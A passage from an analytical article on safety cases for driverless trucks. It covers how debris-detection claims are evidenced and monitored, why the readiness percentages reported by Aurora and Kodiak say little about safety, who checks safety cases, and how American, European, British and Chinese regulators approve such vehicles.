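The October 2025 guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, concentrates on the claims at the bottom of the tree, which evidence must support directly. It works with either notation and, according to Beuse, covers both routine driving and rare scenarios. Aurora says that it already exceeds the guidance, but this is weak evidence about the company because it helped write the document. The emphasis on bottom-level claims is still sensible, because a test can disprove a specific claim such as "the truck detects a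 30 cm tyre fragment from 212 metres at night", whereas almost no result would disprove "the truck handles debris well".

Checking whether the evidence is good enough is a separate task. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes examining the support for each claim separately, including the procedures behind it. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) finds that developers have put far more effort into building cases than anyone has into ways of evaluating them.

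A developer can't produce a safety case just by following all these documents. Loba and colleagues argue that compiling the reports that standards require doesn't guarantee a sound argument, and they call the current set of standards far from flawless. But they point out that ISO 26262 allows engineers to revise earlier work, even though they have seen companies treat it as a one-time analysis. This is fairer to the standards than Smith's description of traditional functional safety as an analysis that engineers do once and then leave alone.

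### Why machine-learned perception is hard to prove

Conventional safety engineering works best when engineers can write down what a system should do. For example, an air brake system might be required to turn on a warning when the pressure drops below 60 psi. An engineer can find the code responsible and test it at 59, 60 and 61 psi. If the code is simple and those tests pass, there is little reason to doubt that the warning will also come on at 45 psi.

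Nobody can write a rule like that for debris in terms of pixels and laser points, so developers train a neural network instead. The network's ability to detect tyres is spread over millions of weights, so engineers can't inspect the part that does it. A successful test with one tyre is limited evidence that the network will detect another at a different angle or in the shadow of a bridge. Engineers also have to repeat the tests after they retrain the network.

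The requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can fully specify a highway environment when designing a system. Loba and colleagues call this kind of environment an "open context".

Claims about perception therefore have to be statistical, such as "the system detects at least 99.9% of these objects from this distance". A claim like this depends on the test data as much as on the network, so ISO/PAS 8800 bases much of the safety argument on the data. Loba and colleagues note that the standard treats this argument as work that continues throughout the AI system's life. For the debris branch, the developer would have to specify in advance how many recordings of dark rubber at night it needs, then show that it has them and that they are labelled correctly.

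Developers can also surround the network with simpler parts that engineers can check in the traditional way. Aurora calls its planner's mix of learned behaviour and fixed rules "Verifiable AI". Engineers can prove that the planner never chooses a path through a red light that the perception system has detected, but they can't prove in the same way that the system will detect the light, or a tyre in the lane.

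### Keeping the case alive after launch

A safety case describes the truck, the roads and the company at the time of writing, but brakes wear, software changes and new kinds of cargo appear. A safety performance indicator is a number tracked during operation and used to detect when an assumption in the safety case may no longer hold.

Aurora gives the example of hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response to a car that cuts in, but if hard stops become more frequent than usual, something has probably changed, and Aurora investigates. It also uses data such as the system's reaction times, the distance its trucks keep from other road users, faults, inspection results and measures of safety culture. These indicators serve as evidence for claims in the safety case.

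A good indicator for the debris branch has to give a warning before anyone is hurt. Late detections are too rare to provide that warning. If 25 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year and met one piece of debris every 5,000 miles, the fleet would meet 1,000 pieces a year. At the permitted rate of 0.1%, it would detect about one of them late. Even if a software release tripled that rate, the developer might need a year or more to notice.

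The average distance at which the truck first detects debris is much more informative, because every encounter adds a measurement. Suppose the average is 230 metres and individual detections typically vary by 30 metres either way. If a new release reduced the average to 215 metres, 36 encounters would be enough to show the drop clearly, and the same 25 trucks would have that many in about two weeks. The developer could then go back to the old software before any truck had hit anything.

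The developer can also monitor the assumptions in the other parts. After a truck brakes hard, engineers can check its logs to see whether it reached the deceleration assumed in the stopping distances. When a truck passes a mapped sign in fog, they can compare its estimate of its sensor range with the distance at which it detected the sign, though they still need tests with dark objects. Kodiak's safety director, Frank Fratrik, includes this kind of continual checking in the company's approach.

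Average detection distances leave out debris that the truck never detected, so the developer has to look for it in other ways. An unexplained jolt in the truck's motion data might come from a tyre fragment passing under the wheels. Terminal inspections can reveal cuts in a tyre or a dent in the bumper that doesn't match anything in the log. Such unexplained damage is evidence against the claim about debris detection, and the developer should reopen that claim.

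## Where can a safety case fail, and who checks it?

The company that develops a driverless truck writes its safety case, produces nearly all the evidence and decides when the case is finished. Outsiders have published evaluations of Aurora's safety management and Kodiak's driving style, but neither evaluation tested whether the truck detects hazards early enough. Outside checks matter because a safety case can look complete and still be wrong.

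### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the risk of fuel leaking near a very hot air duct and prevented the loss.

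Haddon-Cave found that the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted this without reading the reports.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, drew on the Nimrod accident in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

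If a truck brakes late for a strip of tyre in heavy spray, an engineer who wants to close the safety case's claim about debris may put it down to unusual spray. Someone trying to disprove the claim would ask how often such spray occurs. Loba and colleagues warn that building safety arguments around existing evidence has contributed to severe incidents, including in aviation. They also describe avoiding liability as a key reason for having a safety argument. That motive could strengthen the bias towards confirming claims, because engineers who expect a court to read the case may hesitate to record doubts.

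### Looking for reasons a claim might be false

The best reply to Leveson is to make the search for problems part of the safety case. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described a method in which engineers list the defeaters for each claim and then try to eliminate them. Take the claim that a truck detects a 30 cm tyre fragment from 212 metres at night:

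- The claim may simply be false. Perhaps a truck in the fleet has already detected such a fragment only at 150 metres.
- The evidence may be faulty. The test fragments might have been cleaner, and so more reflective, than real ones.
- The evidence may be sound but not support the claim. If every test took place on one track, the network may have learned what that track looks like.

Engineers can investigate each of these, and any doubt they can't remove stays in the case for reviewers to see. The method also gives a simple measure of confidence, the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. But a team that identifies only one defeater and eliminates it gets a perfect score.

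Confidence can also be a probability, though probabilities are hard to combine. If a case needs all of its 500 claims to be true, and engineers are 99.9% sure of each one independently, the chance that they are all true is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

61% isn't a fair estimate for a real safety case either, because the claims overlap and some matter little. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that the proposed methods for calculating confidence can give implausible results. Confidence is more useful when stated for each claim. If engineers are 99.9% sure of the brake warning and 70% sure of debris detection, a review board knows to examine debris detection more closely.

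Looking for defeaters answers much of Leveson's objection if the people looking have an incentive to find them. A team with a launch date to meet will probably list only the ones it can eliminate. Kodiak's BreakPoint tool partly addresses this problem because it searches for signal errors that make the truck crash, regardless of what the engineers hope to find.

### What can a tidy argument leave out?

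A truck can be dangerous even if every claim in its safety case is true, because the safety case can omit a necessary claim. For example, a developer can correctly argue that a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard and that pulling over removes that hazard. The safety case also needs to claim that the car checks that nobody is underneath it before it pulls over. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

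The debris branch described earlier also has a gap, because its distances are only sufficient for debris that is lying still. If a wheel comes off an oncoming lorry and rolls towards the truck at 40 mph, it covers 157 metres in the 8.8 seconds the truck needs to stop on a dry road. The truck would have to detect the wheel from about 306 metres away to stop by the time it arrived, but the branch requires detection from only 149 metres.

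Developers can reduce this risk by comparing their case with lists that other people wrote, such as the topics in UL 4600. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), written at the safety firm Edge Case Research, provides a public reference argument. Crash reports and fleet data add hazards that no author thought of. But if every developer checks its case against the same reference, they will all miss whatever the reference leaves out.

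### Strong claims on weak evidence

A safety case can make the right claim but base it on evidence that can't support it. For example, it might cite a simulation that bypasses the sensors as proof that the truck detects hazards.

One way to judge a piece of evidence is to work out how likely the truck would be to pass the same test if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if it is false)

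Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the truck detects tyres early enough. In a simulation that supplies the tyre's position, the truck passes 99% of the time whether or not it can detect tyres early enough, so the assessor's estimate should stay at 50% even after 50,000 passes. If a replay test on real sensor data instead has a 95% chance of a pass when the truck can detect them early enough and a 20% chance when it can't, one pass raises the estimate to 83%.

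Repeating a test until the software passes also weakens the test as evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, point out that software that passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. The software may still fail in a situation that differs slightly from the tests. They also object to the assumption, made in the usual statistics for test miles, that failures are random and independent.

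The remedy is to grade the evidence separately from the argument. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by a team at Waymo, rates the support for each claim, alone and together with the others, and then rates each piece of evidence. The team says this isn't conclusive on its own but is a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole case. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2025) gives criteria and examples for finding gaps and judging uncertainty. Both methods still need an assessor willing to give low grades.

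Developers also need to apply this to evidence about their own procedures. Aurora says its process evidence may include "informal internal audit reports". Such reports might be enough to show that staff followed a labelling procedure, but they would be weak evidence that nobody used the test objects in training.

### The case for and against secrecy

Aurora's first public framework contained only the top four levels of its claims, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported at the time. None of the main truck developers has published most of its evidence. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) notes that "just trust us" doesn't convince most Americans, who told the motoring group AAA they fear self-driving technology.

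Developers have some good reasons to keep evidence private. Test results would help competitors, and a list of objects the truck detects poorly would help anyone who wanted to cause a crash. Much of the evidence also consists of sensor recordings that few outsiders could interpret.

None of this explains why developers don't publish a few basic results. A developer could report the distance at which its truck detects a standard dark object, and how often the truck misses it, without revealing how the software works. It could also publish how many failed requirements its review board accepted and what they covered. Secrecy is a bigger problem for trucks than for cars, because a testing institute can buy an ordinary car and test it with a dummy, but can't easily buy a driverless truck.

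*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one option between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which government bodies or accredited third parties check each case, including whether the evidence is authentic. A registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. The proposal covers AI systems in general, but it would suit trucks well because each software release can weaken old evidence.

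### What does "93% complete" mean?

Kodiak put its completeness figure, called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, at 93% in September 2026, and Kodiak itself judges what counts as complete. Aurora used a measure of the same name before its launch. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, described it as a weighted measure of completeness across some 460 claims, according to Trucking Dive.

| Reported level | Aurora, Dallas–Houston | Kodiak, highway |
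|---|---|---|
| 84% | End of September 2023 | February 2026 |
| 93% | Mid-January 2024 | End of August 2026 |
| 97% | End of October 2024 | – |
| 99% | End of January 2025 | End of October 2026 |
| Driverless highway service | Around the end of April 2025 | Planned by the end of 2026 |

Aurora went from 84% to 93% in under four months, then took a year to gain six more points. Kodiak took about six months to cover the first stretch and two months to cover the second. The two companies may define and weight their claims differently, so Kodiak's faster finish isn't evidence that it rushed. But a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of work, let alone risk.

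The risk that remains at any moment is roughly

R = Σ pᵢhᵢ (open claims) + Σ qᵢhᵢ (closed claims) + U

Here hᵢ is the expected harm if claim i is false, pᵢ is the chance that an open claim is false, and qᵢ is the chance that a closed claim is false. U is the risk from hazards that no claim covers. A progress figure depends only on how many claims are in the first sum.

Even the first sum can shrink much more slowly than the number of open claims. Suppose a case has 100 claims, where ten hard ones carry 9% of the risk each and 90 easy ones share the remaining 10%. If the developer closes the easy claims first, 63% of the risk remains after 93 claims are closed, and 9% remains after 99. If it closes the hard ones first, less than 1% remains after 93.

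Some evidence suggests that the hard claims in a safety case are the last to be completed. When Aurora's measure stood at 97%, the company postponed its launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025. According to Newsday, Urmson told investors that the remaining obstacles were mainly some elements of driving on surface streets and through highway construction.

A progress figure also gives a developer a reason not to look for new hazards. If a company has closed 465 of 500 claims and then finds that it needs ten more, its score falls from 93% to 91%. Aurora's and Kodiak's published figures have only gone up. The companies may have found few new hazards late on, or they may have fitted new ones under existing claims.

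A safety case can still have flaws when its developer counts it as complete. Kodiak counts the safety case for its industrial trucks as 100% complete, but hasn't said whether BreakPoint found the problem with stalled vehicles on those routes before or after the case reached 100%. The process worked as it should if BreakPoint found the problem before then, but if it found the problem later, the case had been counted as complete while it contained a false claim or lacked one it needed.

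Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, defends the measure by saying "we know exactly what stands between us and driver-out long-haul operations". That is a fair description of a schedule, and investors can use it that way. EVMagz reports a similar figure of 90.1% for PlusAI, another American truck developer. A list of the open claims would be much more informative about safety than any of these percentages.

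### Who does the checking?

| Who checks | What they can examine | Can they stop a launch? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company review board | Everything | Yes | Members also run the departments that have to deliver the truck |
| Outside advisory board | What the company shows them | Not in Aurora's description | They advise on the general approach |
| Paid assessor | What the contract covers | Only if the company agrees | The client chooses the scope |
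| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Where the law allows | Developers have more specialists |

Aurora's Safety Review Board consists of the heads of departments such as software, hardware and operations. Each is responsible for the risks from their own department, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. These people know the system best and can order more work, but they also suffer most from a delay. Aurora tries to offset this by letting any employee report a problem that might justify grounding the fleet, and by promising not to punish people who raise concerns.

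Aurora has also had an outside Safety Advisory Board since 2021. Its five members include a former head of NHTSA, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and a former Boeing safety pilot. They meet Aurora every month and have ridden in its trucks. Their experience equips them to ask difficult questions, but Aurora describes their role as giving an outside perspective on its overall approach, which is much less thorough than examining 500 claims.

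The most substantial published assessment of a truck developer is an audit that Aurora commissioned from the German testing company TÜV SÜD in June 2024. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety managers and randomly chosen employees. They concluded that Aurora went beyond industry guidance and that its safety management system was effective.

The audit covered how the company handles safety, such as how staff report problems and who is responsible for each risk. These practices are worth checking because the Nimrod safety case failed largely through carelessness and deference. But the auditors didn't assess how far away the truck detects a tyre, and they finished months before the safety case was complete.

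Kodiak's outside evaluation is the Nauto driving score. In The Trucker's *Kodiak's self-driving trucks receive top safety score*, Burnette says such independent validation supplements Kodiak's internal analyses, which is a roughly accurate description.

Assessors have looked at whole safety cases, but mostly in private. Michael Wagner, co-author of the open framework, describes one method in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. The assessor finds missing claims by tracing the developer's argument to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, including the open framework. A separate procedure rates the quality of the evidence for each argument. Wagner applied the method to several developers' cases and repeated it as they revised them. He reports that tracing claims to industry standards made the assessments efficient and helped identify potential gaps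 early.

This addresses the objections about completeness and weak evidence, and a gap found early is much easier to fix than one found just before launch. However, the abstract names no developers, so the public can't use the paper to judge any particular truck. Wagner is also judging his own method, partly against a reference he helped to write. An assessor who helps a developer improve its case over many rounds may find it harder to reject the final version.

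Commercial ties between assessors and developers are a further complication. Edge Case sells a safety platform called Guardian, and Torc is its first publicly announced commercial partner. This isn't improper, and the field is so small that most experts have worked for a developer. But an assessment would be more convincing if the assessor disclosed such ties, chose which claims to examine and had the right to publish the result.

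A business partner can sometimes have more influence than an assessor. Paccar had observers put back in the cabs even though Aurora had closed its safety case. A truck maker has its own reputation and liability to protect, and it can refuse to cooperate, but it doesn't have to explain its decisions publicly.

Regulators can demand evidence and publish their reasoning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the kind of detection distances that truck developers do not publish. FMCSA's published review of the warning-beacon studies found flaws that the companies' own reviewers had missed or accepted. A regulator would need far more time and expertise to check whether a neural network can detect a tyre in the rain than to review those studies of a flashing light.

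## What do regulators require before a truck drives without a person?

In Texas, a company can take the driver out of its trucks without showing any government agency how far ahead the trucks detect hazards. Before allowing this, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews a description of the safety case and requires a million test miles. European authorities examine the evidence before they approve a vehicle. None of them appears to require a driverless truck to detect a dark object from a stated distance.

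| Place | Who decides | Safety case | Rule on hazard detection | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Not required | None | Report to NHTSA, which can seek a recall |
| Texas | State DMV, on the company's statement | Not required | The truck must be able to obey traffic law | DMV can restrict or withdraw permission |
| California | State DMV, after a review | Description submitted | General duty, plus declared weather limits | Crash data and reports; DMV can restrict or suspend |
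| EU | A national approval authority | Safety evidence submitted | Must cover debris and lost loads | Manufacturer reports; authority can act on the approval |
| Germany | Federal vehicle authority, then a road authority | Safety concept submitted | The vehicle must obey traffic law unaided | Stored data goes to the federal authority on request |
| Britain (planned) | Transport secretary | Detailed rules to come | As safe as careful and competent drivers | Independent inspectors |
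| China | Ministries and local governments | Depends on the permit | Tests before the permit | Data from before the crash; permit can be suspended |

### What American federal law covers

The United States relies on self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every federal safety standard and sells it without waiting for approval. NHTSA can test the vehicle afterwards, investigate defects and order a recall. FMVSS 121 sets a truck's stopping distance, but no standard sets the distance at which an automated truck must detect an obstacle. A truck that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every standard without anyone outside the company testing its perception.

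NHTSA regulates vehicle design, which includes hazard detection, and FMCSA regulates the carriers that run the vehicles, including inspections, maintenance and drivers' hours. FMCSA wrote its rules with human drivers in mind but interprets them as not requiring one, according to FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks*. Developers needed an exemption from the rule on warning triangles because that rule did rely on a person.

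Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered developers to report crashes that happen while an ADS is driving or within 30 seconds of its being switched off. Developers have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put them in hospital, and report most others monthly. The crash counts given earlier come from this order. The order doesn't cover late detections, so if a truck brakes at the last moment and just misses a tyre, the developer doesn't have to report it.

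On 3 September, the Department of Transportation released a 2026 to 2030 strategy for wider use of self-driving trucks (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes it as a road map that creates no binding obligations. Most of it lists rules that the agencies intend to write. FMCSA, for example, is drafting one on how to operate, inspect and maintain automated trucks. The agency was due to propose that rule in August but hadn't done so when the strategy came out, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

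NHTSA's part of the plan matters more for hazard detection. The US Department of Transportation promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA expects to choose skills that an automated driving system must have and to assess them with objective, repeatable tests. One such test could put a dark 30 cm object in the path of a truck doing 65 mph and measure how far away the truck detects it. But NHTSA is only preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any rule, so a binding test is probably years away.

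### Two bills that would require a safety case

The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would create the first federal framework for automated trucks. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to show, through a documented safety case, that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill in detail, but despite the title, only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. In June the bill was waiting for a vote of the full House, which does not appear to have taken place since.

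"A human-driven vehicle" could mean one with an average driver or one with an attentive driver, and the second would be a much stricter standard.

The bill would also make NHTSA's crash-reporting order permanent and require a person on board any truck whose load needs hazardous-materials signs. A committee that includes unions, developers, police and insurers would recommend further standards on topics including tests of driving skills and a limit on how many trucks one remote worker can be responsible for.

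The SELF DRIVE Act, a separate bill on vehicle safety, would also require a safety case. According to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the bill would also set up a national database of crashes and mileage. Outsiders could use that data to calculate crash rates for automated trucks.

This bill has less support. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June, the two parties on the full committee still had not reached an agreement.

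Neither bill would necessarily require the government to check a company's safety case before its trucks are deployed. According to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their trucks, objects that the SELF DRIVE Act would make companies write a safety case without requiring the government to verify it before deployment.

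### Texas: permission on the company's word

Texas has allowed vehicles to drive without a person since 2017. When Aurora began its driverless service in May 2025, it needed no specific state permit. Each truck had to be registered and insured, carry a data recorder and be able to obey traffic law.

A few weeks later, Texas passed Senate Bill 2807, which required companies to start obtaining a permit for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. To get the permit, a company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It must also give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The Texas DMV can restrict, suspend or cancel the permit if the vehicles endanger the public.

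The company doesn't have to submit a safety case or drive a minimum number of miles. Obeying traffic law is also a weak test of hazard detection, because a truck that never speeds or crosses a line can still fail to detect a tyre in its lane.

### California: a safety case and a million miles

California used to ban automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads and lost ground to Texas and Arizona as a result, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, and the DMV then worked on rules to allow them, Mishra (2026) reports. The DMV finalised those rules on 28 April 2026.

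In California, a developer has to go through three stages, each with its own permit. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing stages, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service.

| Stage | Miles required first | Share that must be in California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads, but tests in controlled conditions | – |
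| Testing without a driver | 500,000 with a driver | At least 100,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Another 500,000 without a driver | At least 100,000 |

Developers can drive up to 400,000 of the miles required for each permit in other states if they give California the same reports on them. So Aurora's driverless miles in Texas could count towards the last stage.

A million miles of driving is useful for finding common faults but can't prove that a truck is safe. A fleet that drives that far has a 63% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once in a million miles. Even if it has no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be about 200 times the human rate.

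Developers must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case and describe the evidence for it, even to test with a driver in the cab. The description must cover 14 subjects, from remote assistance to what the company does after a crash. In the part on testing, developers may, but need not, explain how their tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios, the two areas they should shrink under ISO 21448.

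Before deploying a truck, a developer must also certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations in line with traffic law. The developer must list the conditions in which the truck can't drive reliably, such as fog, snow or black ice, and explain how the truck detects weather that requires it to stop. The rule doesn't specifically require numerical limits.

The DMV then decides whether the truck poses an "unreasonable risk", and it can consult outside experts. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define the term. The rules still require much more than NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, such as the one Kodiak published in December. NHTSA neither approves those reports nor comments on them.

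Once a truck is in commercial service, the developer needs the DMV's approval for any of seven changes. They include adding a new type of road, adding a new truck model, raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, and removing a declared limit such as fog. Each application requires 250,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. New software and a new lidar on the same truck model aren't among the seven changes, so a developer could retrain its perception network without applying for an amended permit.

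The rules also limit where trucks can go and what they can carry. Driverless trucks must stay on specified routes, and they can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the roads are on a direct route between places such as depots. No automated truck can carry an oversize load or bulk liquids.

The truck must record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a crash, and the developer must keep that data for three years. At 65 mph, a truck covers 870 metres in 30 seconds, so the data should show when the truck first detected the obstacle. The DMV can reduce the number of trucks, ban driving in certain weather or require a person in the cab again. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend the permit immediately.

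### The lawsuit in California

Aurora and Kodiak received the first heavy-truck permits in August 2026, for testing with a safety driver. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office.

On 5 August, a few days before the DMV issued the permits, Teamsters California asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. The union argues that the DMV avoided a required study of the economic effects of driverless trucks and failed to properly weigh the risk to other road users. The first argument is about procedure, so the union could win without the court deciding whether the trucks are safe. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

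Congress could also undo part of California's system. The BUILD America 250 Act would make clear that the federal government's existing power to override state truck-safety laws covers automated trucks. If the bill becomes law before the federal safety standard is ready, developers could argue that California can't enforce its own requirements in the meantime.

### The United Nations regulations

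European countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum whose members recognise one another's approvals.

UN Regulation No. 157 is one of the few rules anywhere that specify a detection distance. It covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorways, with a driver in the seat to take over. At 90 km/h (56 mph), the top speed that EU speed limiters allow heavy trucks, the system must detect what is at least 75 metres ahead. A vehicle can stop within that distance if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 5 m/s². With the more cautious figures used earlier for a loaded truck, stopping from the same speed takes 116 metres.

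For systems that need no driver, UN experts agreed a draft regulation in January 2026, to go to the full forum for a vote in June. It takes a different approach, with four duties:

1. The manufacturer runs a safety management system, which the authority audits.
2. It writes a safety case, which the authority assesses.
3. The vehicle goes through tests on tracks and public roads.
4. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety problems.

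The standard in the draft UN regulation is a competent and careful human driver. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after a vote, so one adopted in June would not apply before about the start of 2027.

The forum has also been working on a parallel version for countries without type approval. Fischer writes that NHTSA is helping to shape it, and that the US government wants other countries to recognise American self-certification. If they did, a truck maker could sell abroad on its own declaration that its trucks comply, and the authority's assessment would lose much of its purpose.

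Loba and colleagues see a legal benefit for manufacturers in these requirements. If regulators expect a safety argument before approval, having one is normal good practice, which lowers the risk that a court will find the vehicle defective. They also criticise regulations for using the word "safety" in different senses.

### The European Union and Germany

The EU has approval rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which cover goods vehicles running between fixed points. A manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state and submits its safety evidence. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses the evidence and has the vehicle tested. Each country still decides where the vehicle can drive.

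The regulation lists debris and lost loads among the obstacles the system must respond to. It also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving, which at 50 mph is one death per 500 million miles. American large trucks are involved in between eight and nine deaths over that distance. The target is a guide, and no manufacturer could drive far enough before approval to prove that its system meets it, so the authority has to rely on tests and analysis. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events within a month.

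Germany passed its own law in 2021, a year before the EU rules. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first approves the vehicle, and a second authority then approves the roads it will use. A qualified person must supervise remotely and be able to switch the system off. The owner must store driving data and give it to the federal authority on request. Checking individual roads makes sense for hazard detection because a hill or a bend can hide a stopped car from every sensor, but each new route needs another approval.

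Developers can also get a German permit for trials with a safety driver. Germany's economy ministry funded one such project, on driverless transport between logistics centres, and the project also supported Loba and colleagues' research.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 isn't fully in force. The government plans to complete the system in the second half of 2027, and the early permits planned for 2026 are for passenger services, not freight.

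Under the Act, the transport secretary authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company takes responsibility for how those vehicles drive. The operator of a vehicle with nobody in charge on board needs a separate licence. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to make roads safer overall. The law commissions whose work led to the Act recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

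Independent inspectors will investigate crashes to find the causes, not to assign blame. This could encourage engineers to be open about what the truck failed to detect. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving false information, will be a crime.

China has no single national permit for driverless trucks. Four ministries began a trial programme in November 2023 in which manufacturers and transport operators apply together. Their vehicles must pass tests before running on approved roads. Cities and provinces also issue their own test permits, which usually require a person in the driver's seat at first.

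Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 are stricter on trucks than on robotaxis. An automated truck should in principle carry a safety operator, and it can't carry dangerous goods. China's 2021 road-test rules require vehicles to save at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash, three times as much as California requires. The government has been drafting a compulsory national safety standard for automated driving systems, which would make requirements vary less between cities.

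### Should regulators approve trucks first or act afterwards?

Developers want a single set of national rules. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, says the SELF DRIVE Act would bring "strong safety standards, and the regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. The bill's supporters in Congress argue that automation will save lives because human error causes most crashes, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports. In his office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), Rep. Vince Fong, who wrote the truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act, points to other countries' rapid progress with automated trucks.

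In California, critics of the draft rules also argued that the DMV was asking for more than the industry's own definition of a safety case, and that outside experts might leak secrets. The DMV rejected the first objection and said contracts would address the second. Kodiak's Don Burnette nevertheless called the final rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*), so developers evidently accept prior approval when the alternative is a ban.

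OOIDA argues against self-certification by pointing to the electronic devices that log drivers' hours, which federal rules require in most long-distance trucks. The makers certify these devices themselves, and some turned out to be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The comparison is fair, although a logging device is far easier to check than a neural network.

Safety groups worry that Congress will weaken state regulation before strong federal rules are in place to replace it. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety in January, expressed "grave concerns" about the federal power claimed in the SELF DRIVE Act. Brooks also argued that manufacturers typically charge extra for life-saving technology when the law doesn't require it.

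Enforcement after the fact works well for defects that show up quickly and do little harm, but much less well for rare, deadly ones. Suppose a new software release makes trucks miss unlit objects and causes one fatal crash every 20 million miles, more than three times the human rate. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would have two such crashes a year. NHTSA might not recognise the pattern until several people had died. An approval authority could find the defect before anyone was hurt, but only if it asked for the right test and had staff who could judge the result.

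California's mileage rules probably aren't the main reason approval takes time. A fleet of 25 trucks could drive the 250,000 miles required for an amended permit in less than three weeks, and a start-up with five trucks would need about three months. Developers have a better argument against the open-ended review that follows, because they can't know in advance what the DMV will consider an unreasonable risk.

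A federal detection test could avoid much of this dispute. Manufacturers would certify their own results, as they already do for brakes, and NHTSA could repeat the test on a truck from the fleet. The test would work for standard objects, such as a dark tyre fragment or a dummy lying in the lane. It couldn't cover every strange load or overturned trailer, so regulators would still need a safety case for those, read by someone outside the company.
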